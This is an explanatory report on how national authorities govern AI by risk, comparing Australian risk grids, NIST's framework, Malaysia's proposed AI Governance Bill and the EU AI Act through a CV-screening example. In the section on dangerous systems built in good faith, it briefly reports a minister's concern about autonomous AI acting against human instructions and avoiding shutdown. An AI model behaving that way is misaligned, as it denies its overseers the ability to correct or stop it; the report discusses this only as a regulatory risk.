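# How a national authority governs AI by risk: frameworks, assessments, testing and international cooperation

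## What a risk framework is and what an authority does with it

Risk-based regulation of AI means sorting AI systems by how much harm they could do and setting heavier duties for those that could do more. This requires a written method for the sorting, and usually a public body that keeps the method current and checks that companies and agencies follow it. The European Union and South Korea have put such methods into law. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, Canada scores the systems its own government uses, and Malaysia plans a central authority. Appaya and Ng (2024), in *Global Trends in AI Governance*, a World Bank overview, counted over 70 countries with published AI policies or initiatives. They found that binding law gives clear, enforceable rules but costs a lot to run and can go out of date, while principles and standards adapt more easily but are not binding.

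For example, an employer buys a CV-screening tool from a software vendor. The tool scores each application against the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. To read the CVs, it sends them to a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies use to build their own systems. A company in another country develops and runs that model. The foreign company and the vendor are both developers ("providers" in EU law), because each shapes what the tool can do. The employer is the deployer, the party that uses the tool. A national authority can easily reach the employer and can usually reach the vendor, but it may have no practical power over the foreign company.

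### Rating a risk

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Severity has to cover how many people a harm reaches, how long it lasts and how bad it is for each of them. A risk framework is the authority's written method for naming harms, rating risks and attaching duties to the ratings. A risk tier is a group of systems that carry the same duties because their risk is similar.

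Many frameworks use a grid to rate risk. *Risk assessment for use of AI*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, contains a simple one for government agencies. It accompanied an earlier version of the government's AI policy. An official picks a consequence from the rows and a likelihood from the columns, and reads the rating where they meet.

| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
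|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |

Suppose the employer worries that the tool will mark down good applicants who took years out to raise children. At first, a recruiter reads every CV and uses the ranking only to decide which to read first. The employer judges the harm unlikely and its consequence minor, which gives a low rating. Then a test shows that the tool scores career breaks harshly. The employer raises the likelihood to possible, which raises the rating to medium even though the consequence is still minor. Later, the employer lets the tool reject the bottom half of applicants without anyone reading their CVs. Losing the chance of a job is much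 worse than waiting longer for a reply, so the employer raises the consequence to major, and the rating becomes high.

The grid is coarse. A harm of moderate consequence stays at medium as its likelihood rises from unlikely to likely. A rare but severe harm and a likely but minor one are both rated medium, even if the first is several deaths and the second a slow web page. An authority concerned about rare disasters probably needs a separate rule for them.

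Two officials can also put the same harm in different cells. To narrow the differences, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes each level of consequence in words. For access to public services, "insignificant" covers brief inconvenience with no actual barrier, and "minor" covers limited, reversible problems. New South Wales leaves less to personal judgement. iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* that the state had replaced what its Office for AI called "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a more rigid procedure that sets the level of oversight automatically and could cut the work from days to under half an hour. This should make ratings more consistent, but it may also miss more harms, since a fixed procedure covers only those its designers thought of.

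A rating also depends on which safeguards the official counts. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) separates inherent risk, the level with only the standard controls in place, from residual risk, the level that remains after new safeguards. Automatically rejecting job applicants might have a high inherent risk but a medium residual risk if a recruiter must review every rejection. The lower rating is justified only if recruiters actually do this.

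An agency's duties depend on the risk rating of each AI use. According to a summary for members by the Australian professional body ACS (2025), a high-risk use in an Australian agency needs a yearly review and oversight by a designated board or senior executive. The agency must also report the remaining risks and its safeguards to the Digital Transformation Agency. For medium-risk uses, the policy only encourages extra oversight.

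### Assessments and tests

An assessment is a documented judgement of a system's risks and safeguards. The developer, the deployer or an outside body may write it. An evaluation, or test, is an experiment that measures what a system can do or how it behaves. For instance, the vendor could feed the screening tool pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the scores. Without evaluations, an assessment is largely opinion. Even with test results, somebody still has to decide whether, say, a two-point gap in scores is acceptable in hiring.

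Conformity assessment is a narrower procedure for showing, before a product is sold or used, that it meets legal requirements. Either the developer carries it out or an outside body does so through testing, certification and inspection. A screening tool could pass and still be a poor choice for a particular employer, because the procedure checks the tool against a list of requirements and gives little information about that employer's applicants.

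### A use, a system or a model

An authority can rate a use, a whole system or a general-purpose model, and its choice largely decides who has to act.

Australia's scheme for government agencies rates uses. Incidental ones, such as grammar checking in off-the-shelf software, fall outside the policy. Recruitment is on the Digital Transformation Agency's list of areas that call for careful thought, though the agency adds that uses in these areas are not automatically high-risk. The same general-purpose model could do both jobs. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) takes a similar line in its framework for bank examiners, where ratings may depend on the consequences of failure, on how much the system may do by itself and on how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rules-based program with authority to start payments could present more risk than an advanced model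 that only helps staff to draft documents. (The OCC writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what nearly everyone else calls AI. A presidential order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to change the term, and Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions stand for now.)

Rating a whole system means assessing the tool as sold, including the model, the vendor's instructions to it, the interface and the controls. This suits product law, because the vendor can fix faults before sale. The rating depends heavily on what the vendor says the tool is for. In the European Commission's text, a system's "intended purpose" comes from the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials, so a line in a brochure can affect the rating.

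A general-purpose model has no single purpose to rate, so authorities look at its capabilities instead. The EU definitions reserve the term "systemic risk" for risks specific to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Capabilities are hard to measure, so some laws start from a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply. This computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a computer. This kind of rating concerns the foreign company in the CV example and does not cover the employer's conduct. A less capable model can still do harm in hiring if the tool built around it is bad.

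### What an authority can ask for at each stage

The AI lifecycle runs from design and training through testing, release, use and modification to withdrawal. At the design stage, an authority can ask for a risk file, which records the system's purpose, its data, the harms its makers considered and the safeguards they chose. Australian agencies must start the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* at this stage, then finish it and apply the agreed safeguards before deployment. The agency's guidance has officials record non-AI alternatives and suggests that they also record who has authority to stop the system. An employer that asked such questions only after signing a contract would be much less free to act on the answers.

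Test results come next. A developer that is unsure of its system may be able to try it out in a sandbox, a supervised setting with relaxed or adapted rules. In the EU version, the developer and the authority agree on a written plan for a time-limited trial. Appaya and Ng caution that sandboxes take considerable resources and do not scale well, so an authority could hardly put every hiring tool through one. General-purpose models can also go through pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, tests a model before release.

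At release, the authority can require proof of conformity assessment and an entry in a public register. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the AI Act, mentions a central EU database for high-risk systems and a duty on some deployers, including public authorities, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before use. If an employer later finds a fault in a tool, the authority can use the register to start looking for its maker.

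Once people are using the system, the authority can ask the developer to monitor its performance and report incidents. Definitions of an incident vary. The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires more severe physical harm, but it also includes breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights. A screening tool that unlawfully turned away older applicants would probably count under both definitions. If the vendor caught the fault before any employer used the tool, the event would be a hazard under the OECD's definition but not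 a serious incident under the EU's.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such reports, including preventing repeats, revealing new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. To make reports comparable across countries, Perset and colleagues took 88 criteria from four existing sources and cut them to 29, seven of them mandatory. It is less clear who should report. In the CV case, the employer sees the harm first, the vendor probably holds the records, and only the foreign company knows whether it has changed the model. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST about a meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists how to divide responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

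When somebody modifies the system, the authority can ask for a new assessment. As a last step, it can order the system off the market. This power usually belongs to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products already on sale and can order their makers to correct or withdraw them. EU law distinguishes withdrawal, which only stops further supply, from recall, which takes the system back from deployers or disables it, and so also affects applicants whose CVs are already in the queue.

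### Why a rating does not last

The Digital Transformation Agency tells officials to revise their answers when data sources, functions or user groups change. For example, the employer might start using the screening tool to choose staff for redundancy, a new use with worse consequences. The employer might also begin hiring abroad, so that the tool reads CVs in formats and languages the vendor never tested. Or the foreign company might replace the underlying model. The scores could then shift even though the employer and the vendor had changed nothing, and the vendor's test results would apply only to the old version.

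EU law handles this with the idea of a "substantial modification", which the European Commission's text defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A vendor that plans for model updates in advance can therefore avoid some repeat assessments. That is reasonable if the vendor also retests after each update, which it can do only if it learns of the update. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Outside the EU, a small vendor may have to accept whatever notice the model company chooses to give.

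### NIST's shared vocabulary

Much of the language that authorities and companies use for this work comes from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary American framework for organisations of any size and sector. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and making named people responsible, and it applies at every stage. The other three apply to particular systems and stages. For the employer, mapping would mean writing down what the screening tool is for and whom it affects, measuring would mean running tests such as the paired CVs, and managing would mean acting on the results, perhaps by bringing back the recruiter's review. A government that adopts the framework's vocabulary still has to write its own risk tiers and decide what follows from each.

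Version 1.0 dates from 26 January 2023 and remains current, though NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also lists a companion profile on generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note of April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. A profile applies the framework's four functions to a particular setting, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview. Terminology in Washington has changed, and NIST's general AI page is now headed *Super intelligence* (2017), but the framework appears there under its old title. Another country that borrows from the framework would do well to record which version it used, since the next one will reflect American political choices as well as technical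 ones.

### The authority's four tasks

An authority with a framework of this kind has four continuing tasks, which can be used to compare countries. The first is to maintain the framework by revising the list of harms, the tiers and any thresholds as systems change, and by making sure the sectoral leads apply the current version. A sectoral lead is an existing regulator, such as a central bank or health ministry, that applies the national framework in its own field; for the screening tool it might be the labour ministry. The second task is to supervise assessments, which means deciding who must write them, whether anyone outside the company reads them, and what happens when one is wrong. The third is testing, which requires laboratories and skilled staff, or at least the power to make developers test and show their results. The fourth is to work with other countries' technical bodies on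 shared tests, standards and incident reports. For a country where nobody develops large models, this cooperation may be the only way to learn much about the model inside the employer's tool.

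## Malaysia's proposed Central AI Authority

Malaysia plans to give all four of these tasks to one new body. On 10 July 2026 its National AI Office, part of the Digital Ministry, published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill and invited comments until the end of the month. The bill would set up a Central AI Authority with three functions: safety, investigation and enforcement, and "enablement", which means helping organisations use AI well. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the safety function consists of maintaining a risk framework, supervising assessments, supporting testing, developing incident reporting and taking part in international technical cooperation. The ministry was still drafting the bill in late October 2026, so the details may change.

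### From voluntary guidelines to a bill

Malaysia's existing national rules on AI are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation published them in September 2024 as the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, which encourage developers and deployers to follow principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. *Insight into Malaysia's Newly Launched AI Governance & Ethics Guidelines*, from the law firm LHAG, advised companies to comply anyway because the guidelines would become the foundation for later legislation.

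CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* reports that the National AI Office gives two reasons for going further: sectors are developing "differing standards and approaches", and the existing legal tools mostly apply after something has gone wrong. In The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026), the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, describes the bill as a preventive layer on top of existing laws. In the hiring example, somebody would have to check the tool for faults before an applicant complained.

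### Who would have duties

The bill would apply to any AI system sold, put into service, designed, developed or used in Malaysia. It would also apply when a deployer established in Malaysia uses a system that runs on computers abroad. Personal and household uses would be exempt, as would systems used solely for national defence or security.

The broad definition of AI covers any capability or set of methods that lets a system perform functions resembling human cognition, including recommendation and decision support. BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the human-resources software company Workday, asked the office to use the OECD's definition instead. The OECD's definition depends on whether a machine infers from its input how to generate an output. The choice could matter for simple products, such as a program that rejects every CV without a certain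 keyword. Such a program arguably supports a decision but infers very little.

A developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, how well it performs, what limits it has or what risks it may create. Developers include anyone who trains a model, adapts it to a use, builds it into a larger system or modifies it later. A deployer decides whether, where and how to use the system. An employer that retrained the screening tool on its own past hires would probably become a developer as well as a deployer. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, notes that each party's accountability would depend on how much control it has at each stage.

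BSA objects that a single category of developer covers companies with very different knowledge and control. The foreign company that made the model may not know that it is used to screen CVs, and the vendor cannot see how the model was trained. BSA would limit developer duties to those who design a system specifically for a high-risk use, or who substantially modify a system that is already high-risk or becomes so through the change. The foreign company would then probably have no duties for the screening tool. The office links accountability to control, which partly answers the objection, but the bill still has to assign each duty. It also has to cover an employer that pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot not designed for hiring. BSA would make the employer responsible in that case, which seems right, since only the employer knows how it is using the chatbot.

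Developers and deployers of every covered system would owe "due regard" to five principles: human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and responsible data governance. Due regard means actively applying the principles in proportion to the system's nature, context and potential impact. Under the dignity principle, important decisions should not be placed entirely beyond human review, so an employer probably could not let an AI tool reject half the applicants without anyone reading their CVs. It is less clear whether it would be enough for a recruiter to approve a hundred rejections in ten minutes. The office has left such practical questions to later regulations, codes and standards.

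The accountability principle keeps responsibility with identifiable people and organisations because, as Gobind says in Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026), an AI system has no legal personality. This does not settle who pays for harm. The Medical Protection Society, which supports over 4,000 healthcare professionals in Malaysia, complains in *Proposed AI Governance Bill a vital step, but more clarity needed* that the proposal does not cover legal liability. It wants developers, deployers and users to share liability according to their responsibilities, so that a doctor does not automatically bear the cost of a software defect. Malay Mail (2026) reported in January that existing laws would deal with any negative effects of AI, so a rejected applicant seeking compensation would probably have to rely on those laws.

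### The Authority's powers

The Authority would investigate incidents or coordinate the technical fact-finding, identify the systems and parties involved, and issue directions to reduce the risk. It could also compel companies to produce records. To support compliance, it would write guidance and templates, train officials, and run or oversee sandboxes. CyberPeace expects this help to matter more to small businesses than the enforcement powers do.

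One body would thus both promote and regulate AI. A shortage of experts is a fair reason to combine the two jobs, but staff who have helped a company through a sandbox may be slow to investigate it later. In November 2025, before the consultation, the civil-society group Sinar Project (2025) called for an independent AI safety oversight body and a registry of AI systems. Neither law firm lists a registry among the Authority's functions. Without one, the Authority might not know which employers use a faulty tool. The consultation did ask what further safeguards the Authority should have.

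### The risk framework

The framework starts from four baseline harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, and breach of any written law. Officials would then consider how likely and how severe a harm would be, how many people it would affect, how long it would last, and whether it could be undone. The framework has three tiers.

| Tier | Test | Consequence |
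|---|---|---|
| 1: unacceptable risk | Somebody develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm | Prohibition |
| 2: high risk | Nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| 3: low risk | The system shows no foreseeable material AI harm | Due regard for the principles, good practice and lighter compliance |

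Malaysia's proposed tiers depend on intent and on whether a risk exists, whereas the EU's depend largely on lists of uses. The law firms' summaries contain no rule for turning likelihood, severity and the other factors into a tier, so two Malaysian officials could agree on every fact about the screening tool and still disagree about its tier. The Australian grid gives a rating for every combination of likelihood and consequence.

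#### Unfair rejection and the list of harms

Suppose the tool marks down applicants who took years out to raise children. Nobody is killed or injured. Article 8 of the Federal Constitution forbids gender discrimination in appointments by public authorities, so a government agency using the tool might be violating it, but the article is harder to apply to a private employer. If no written law forbids a private employer to penalise career breaks, the rejections are not a listed harm, and the tool could fall into the low tier however many people it turned away.

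However, Rahmat Lim & Partners describes the list of harms as non-exhaustive, so the Authority could presumably recognise others. The office also seems to have hiring in mind. *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership, reports that the paper points to employment as a likely high-risk use, along with clinical care, welfare decisions and critical infrastructure.

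The replies show what the office wants, but they would not help the Authority much in a dispute, because a vendor could argue that it could not have known an unlisted harm would bring duties. CyberPeace reports that several consultation respondents asked for a wider list. Adding the unfair denial of a job, a loan or a public service to the list would close this gap.

BSA wants a narrower framework, but its version would cover hiring more clearly. It suggests that AI systems may be high-risk when they make consequential decisions that determine whether someone gets employment, credit, housing or some other things. A tool that rejects applicants by itself would meet that test, but one that only ranks CVs for a recruiter might not, even if the recruiter never reads the lowest-ranked ones.

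#### The width of the high-risk tier

The second tier requires only "a risk of harm", and breaking any written law counts as harm. Almost any useful system could break some law. For example, a note-taking tool might disclose personal data, and an image generator might copy a protected work. BSA points out that breaking the rules on how government bodies buy office supplies could count the same as breaking laws that prevent bodily harm. Read literally, the high-risk tier would include most business software, and the Authority would have to supervise assessments for all of it.

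The office can best defend itself by pointing to the wording of the low tier, which covers systems without *foreseeable material* harm. A remote or trivial breach should not move a system out of that tier, and officials can use the rating factors to judge what is material. The Authority could also make some requirements voluntary and set different ones for different classes of system, sectors and uses, so a note-taking tool and a medical device would not need the same paperwork even if both were high-risk.

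This defence works only if the bill applies the word "material" to the high tier too. At present, a system with a small but foreseeable risk fits both descriptions. If later instruments set all the real duties, a company will also learn little from its tier about what it must do.

BSA recommends a closed list of high-risk uses with periodic review, and would remove the written-law category or narrow it substantially. With a closed list, the vendor would know whether its system counts as high-risk, but the list would miss new uses until somebody updated it. In Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), Gobind mentions children who become emotionally dependent on AI companions, a risk that an older list could easily have left out. A list of named uses, with a power to add others quickly, would probably serve Malaysia better than either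 extreme.

#### Dangerous systems built in good faith

A vendor that sells a badly inaccurate screening tool does not usually mean to hurt anyone, so the prohibition would not apply. Much more dangerous systems could escape it for the same reason. In October, Gobind cited reports by the AI company Anthropic and told Parliament that the government recognises the risk of autonomous AI acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. A developer would be unlikely to intend such behaviour, so a system that behaved this way would be high-risk at most.

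Relying on intent can also make the prohibition too broad. A fraudster who uses an ordinary chatbot to write scam messages intends harm, so on a literal reading has deployed a prohibited system. BSA wants the bill to make clear that the prohibition applies to the person who misuses a general-purpose system, not to its developer. It would prefer to drop the prohibited tier, partly because criminal law already covers deliberate harm.

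In the office's favour, a system can be strictly controlled without being prohibited. A surgical robot can kill, but few people would ban it for that reason. The high-risk tier would require its developer to assess and monitor it, and the Authority could issue directions if something went wrong. But that may be too late for a system whose first failure could be catastrophic. The Authority would need the power to stop such a system's release, or at least to require safety tests first. A short list of prohibited practices would also help, since officials could apply it without proving intent. BSA asks for such a list if the tier stays.

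### Assessments and testing

The proposal would require a risk assessment for high-risk systems but leaves open how the Authority would supervise it. The vendor might have to send its assessment to the Authority, hire an outside assessor or keep the file in case of an investigation. According to CyberPeace, the EU emphasises checks before deployment, while Malaysia relies more on guidance, sandboxes and incident reports. If the final text keeps this approach, the Authority might not read the vendor's assessment until applicants complain.

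Developers of chatbots and applications aimed at children would also have to carry out regular risk assessments and build in filters against harmful content, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). Regular assessments would catch changes that a single assessment before release would miss. Hiring tools need regular assessments too, since the underlying model may change.

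The Authority could also issue requirements by class of AI system, grouping systems by what they can do and how they work. Duties would then fall mainly on the developer. The bill seems most likely to reach general-purpose models this way. BSA objects that the same model may serve both harmless and high-risk uses, and that the difference usually becomes clear only at deployment. This is a good argument against putting heavy duties on every model, but a weaker one against basic duties such as telling the vendor when the model changes, which only the model company can do.

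"Supporting testing" could range from publishing advice to running a laboratory. High-risk systems would face stricter testing under the bill, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026), but it is unclear who would carry out the tests. One candidate is the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, which the government is developing under an entity called AI Malaysia. Gobind told Parliament on 24 November 2026 that the institute would research, test and assess safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for all sectors that need them.

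The ministry is also developing an AI ethics code, a technical initiative called MY-AISafe and a platform called MY-AI Standards. Together they are meant to provide guidance and safety testing. The standards platform is the furthest along. KPMG (2026) reports that CyberSecurity Malaysia built it, Gobind launched it in March 2026 and it has 12 months to show progress.

The institute's work overlaps with the Authority's safety function, since both would deal with tests and evaluation methods. It could work for the institute to run the tests and the Authority to act on the results. Companies might show more to testers who cannot fine them, but the Authority would then need a right to see any serious finding.

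Access to systems will be a point of dispute. BSA opposes routine disclosure of source code and of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. An outside tester who can submit several thousand paired CVs to the screening tool and read the scores can measure bias without seeing the code or weights. Tests for dangerous capabilities in a large general-purpose model may require closer cooperation from its developer.

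### Incident reports and near misses

The proposed definition of an AI incident includes any failure, weakness, misuse, unexpected effect or near miss that causes or could cause AI-related harm. It therefore covers both what the OECD calls incidents and what it calls hazards. If the vendor found the career-break fault before any employer used the tool, it might still have to report it in Malaysia. Rahmat Lim & Partners states that the reporting requirement applies to all AI incidents. Baker McKenzie writes more cautiously that near misses "can also be considered".

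A report would describe the incident, any foreseeable harm, what the company did to contain it, the root cause if applicable, and the repairs. Members of the public could also complain. The Authority would oversee the investigation, publish or issue findings as it saw fit, and recommend safeguards. Access Partnership adds that the Authority might record cases in a central repository to identify emerging risks. This could be especially useful in hiring, where applicants rarely know why they were rejected. Thirty similar complaints about one tool, from people who applied to different employers, would give the Authority a starting point for an investigation.

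The definition is so broad that it could also produce many useless reports. A tool that reads thousands of CVs will have an "unexpected effect" whenever it misreads an unusual page layout. BSA notes that the paper sets no reporting thresholds or deadlines and appears to cover systems in every tier. BSA would limit mandatory reports to high-risk uses, normally make the deployer responsible for them, and have the reporting period begin only when the company confirms that a reportable incident has occurred.

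Limiting the duty to high-risk uses is sensible, provided that hiring is among them. The other two suggestions would lose information. An employer sees only its own applicants, while the vendor may notice the same fault across all its customers. Starting the reporting deadline at confirmation also gives a company a reason to delay confirmation. The Authority could instead require quick reports of serious harm and accept a periodic summary of near misses from the vendor.

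Companies already report some of these events to other bodies. If the screening tool leaked CVs from a bank, the bank might have to report under the Personal Data Protection Act, the Cyber Security Act and the central bank's rules. BSA wants one report to satisfy all overlapping duties. Gobind has promised to integrate the new system with existing sectoral channels. Xinhua reports that the Health Ministry would cover mental health and the Women, Family and Community Development Ministry would cover social protection. The government is also working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk areas, which it would base on patterns found through sectoral monitoring.

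### Sectoral leads, data and sandboxes

The Authority could appoint sectoral leads and delegate specific powers to them. According to Baker McKenzie, a lead would need sufficient legal authority, technical expertise and governance capacity. It would then turn the national baseline into guidelines or codes for its own sector. CyberPeace gives Bank Negara Malaysia (the central bank) and the Securities Commission as examples. The central bank has already started work on AI in finance, and Rajah & Tann Asia notes that it took comments on a discussion paper until 17 October 2025.

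The arrangement suits credit scoring better than hiring, because every sector hires people. If the central bank, the health ministry and the energy regulator each wrote a code for recruitment software, a vendor might have to maintain three versions of one tool. Access Partnership warns of this kind of inconsistency. Other sectors may have no regulator that meets the conditions, in which case the Authority would presumably keep the work. A single hiring code from the Authority or the labour ministry would avoid both problems. The bill would also need to specify who decides when a lead and the Authority disagree, and whether the Authority can take back delegated powers. The leads' powers were among the consultation questions, so they are still undecided.

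Data protection also crosses sectors. The fifth principle requires developers and deployers to source data properly, protect it and ensure it is fit for purpose, which would overlap with the work of a national data commission if Malaysia created one. To protect privacy, a data commission could tell the vendor to delete applicants' gender and ethnicity, while the Authority might need those details to check the tool for bias. The roles of developer and deployer also don't match those in data-protection law. CyberPeace explains that a deployer handling personal data will usually be a "controller", which decides how to use the data. A developer that hosts a model might be only a "processor", which handles data for somebody else. The bill would have to specify which body leads on a shared case.

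The Authority could run a central sandbox itself, or sectoral leads could run their own with the facilities and expertise they already have. According to Baker McKenzie, the sandboxes are meant for Malaysian developers, start-ups and other businesses. A bank's credit model would fit well in a sandbox run by the central bank. The screening tool would do better in the Authority's sandbox, where the vendor could run it on old applications without affecting anyone's chance of a job.

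How much legal relief a sandbox would offer is unsettled. The Authority could relax its own requirements, but a vendor using real CVs would still have to obey data-protection law unless the bill provided otherwise. Appaya and Ng also caution that sandboxes are costly to run, which is a reason to use existing facilities where a capable regulator has them.

### Foreign developers and international cooperation

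Cooperation with other countries is the least detailed part of the safety function, although Malaysia may need it most. The bill would cover the foreign company whose model reads the CVs, but Malaysian officials could not easily inspect that company or make it pay a fine. According to CyberPeace, the law firm Edwin Lee & Partners raised this gap in its consultation response and asked for an international cooperation mechanism.

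The Authority could instead put pressure on the local parties, for instance by barring employers from using a tool whose model supplier refuses to share test results. The supplier might comply, or it might withdraw from the Malaysian market. Malaysia could also get evidence about a model without confronting the supplier, by working with institutes abroad or through the regional association ASEAN.

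### A slipping timetable

The National AI Office has worked on the subject since January 2025 through seven working groups with 170 experts. On 24 November 2025 Gobind told Parliament that drafting was nearly complete (The Star, *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind*, 2025). In February 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that a risk and classification framework was already going into the proposed law (Malay Mail, 2026). At that point the ministry planned to send the bill to Cabinet by mid-2026. Yet BSA said the July consultation took place at the "pre-drafting stage", so the earlier work had evidently not produced a settled text.

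In July, Access Partnership expected the bill to reach Parliament in November or December. By September, Gobind was allowing for a delay until the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In October, the expected date was early 2027. On 24 November 2026, exactly a year after the "nearly complete" announcement, the minister was still describing to Parliament what the bill would do.

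The delay gives the ministry time to fix the harm list and the tiers, and BSA has asked for a second consultation on the bill's text before it goes to Parliament. It also wants a transition period of at least 12 to 18 months after the detailed rules appear. If the government agrees, the vendor of the screening tool would probably have no binding duties under the new law before mid-2028.

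## The European Union's risk tiers and the national authorities that apply them

The EU's AI Act relies on a list of banned practices and a list of high-risk uses, whereas Malaysia's proposed tiers depend partly on whether somebody intends harm. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the main duties for high-risk uses six days before they were due to start. Because recruitment is on the high-risk list, the vendor of the CV-screening tool can find out fairly exactly what the Act will require, but it does not have to comply until 2 December 2027.

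### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels.

| Level | Examples | What follows | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudification" apps | Ban | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest bans |
| High | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Safeguards, documentation and conformity assessment before sale; monitoring afterwards | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
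| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Notices and labels | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Almost nothing | None |

The levels can overlap. If the vendor adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, the tool is still high-risk, and the chatbot must also tell applicants that they are talking to AI. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) adds that AI-generated images, video and audio must carry machine-readable marks. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add them. At the lowest level, providers and deployers need only take some measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the Omnibus, they had to ensure that staff reached a sufficient level of literacy.

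The newest bans cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system is meant to produce such output, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system for that purpose. Malaysia could word its own prohibition this way, to cover careless developers without punishing a company every time a fraudster misuses its chatbot.

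The older ban on emotion recognition in workplaces would probably apply if the vendor added video interviews and scored each applicant's enthusiasm from facial expressions. It would not apply if the software inferred enthusiasm from the wording of a cover letter, because the Act's current definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

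### Classifying the CV-screening tool

The Act's definition of AI, like the OECD's, depends on inference, so a simple keyword filter probably falls outside it. The screening tool is clearly an AI system because it uses a general-purpose model to score applications.

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can become high-risk. One is through product law. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts or toys. That law must also require an outside body to check the product before sale. The screening tool is not such a product. The Omnibus narrowed this route for other companies. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

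The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The tool analyses and filters job applications and evaluates candidates, and the employment entry includes both uses.

Article 6(3) then offers the vendor a way out. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. To use this exemption, the provider must show that the system has one of four limited purposes:

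- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The vendor might choose the last of these and argue that its ranking only prepares for the recruiter's decision, but this argument is unlikely to succeed under the Commission's draft guidelines. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory under the draft. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the draft's examples of high-risk systems include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates.

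The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including performance at work. Scoring a CV against a job description fits that definition, so the screening tool is high-risk.

A CV-screening tool can remain high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk where it materially influences an employment decision, whoever makes the final choice. Mondaq's *The EU's New High-Risk AI Rulebook* adds that it matters whether decision-makers systematically rely on rankings and scores in practice. The EU method gives a careful employer less credit than the Australian grid does, but it also prevents a vendor from getting a lower rating by promising human review that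 nobody carries out.

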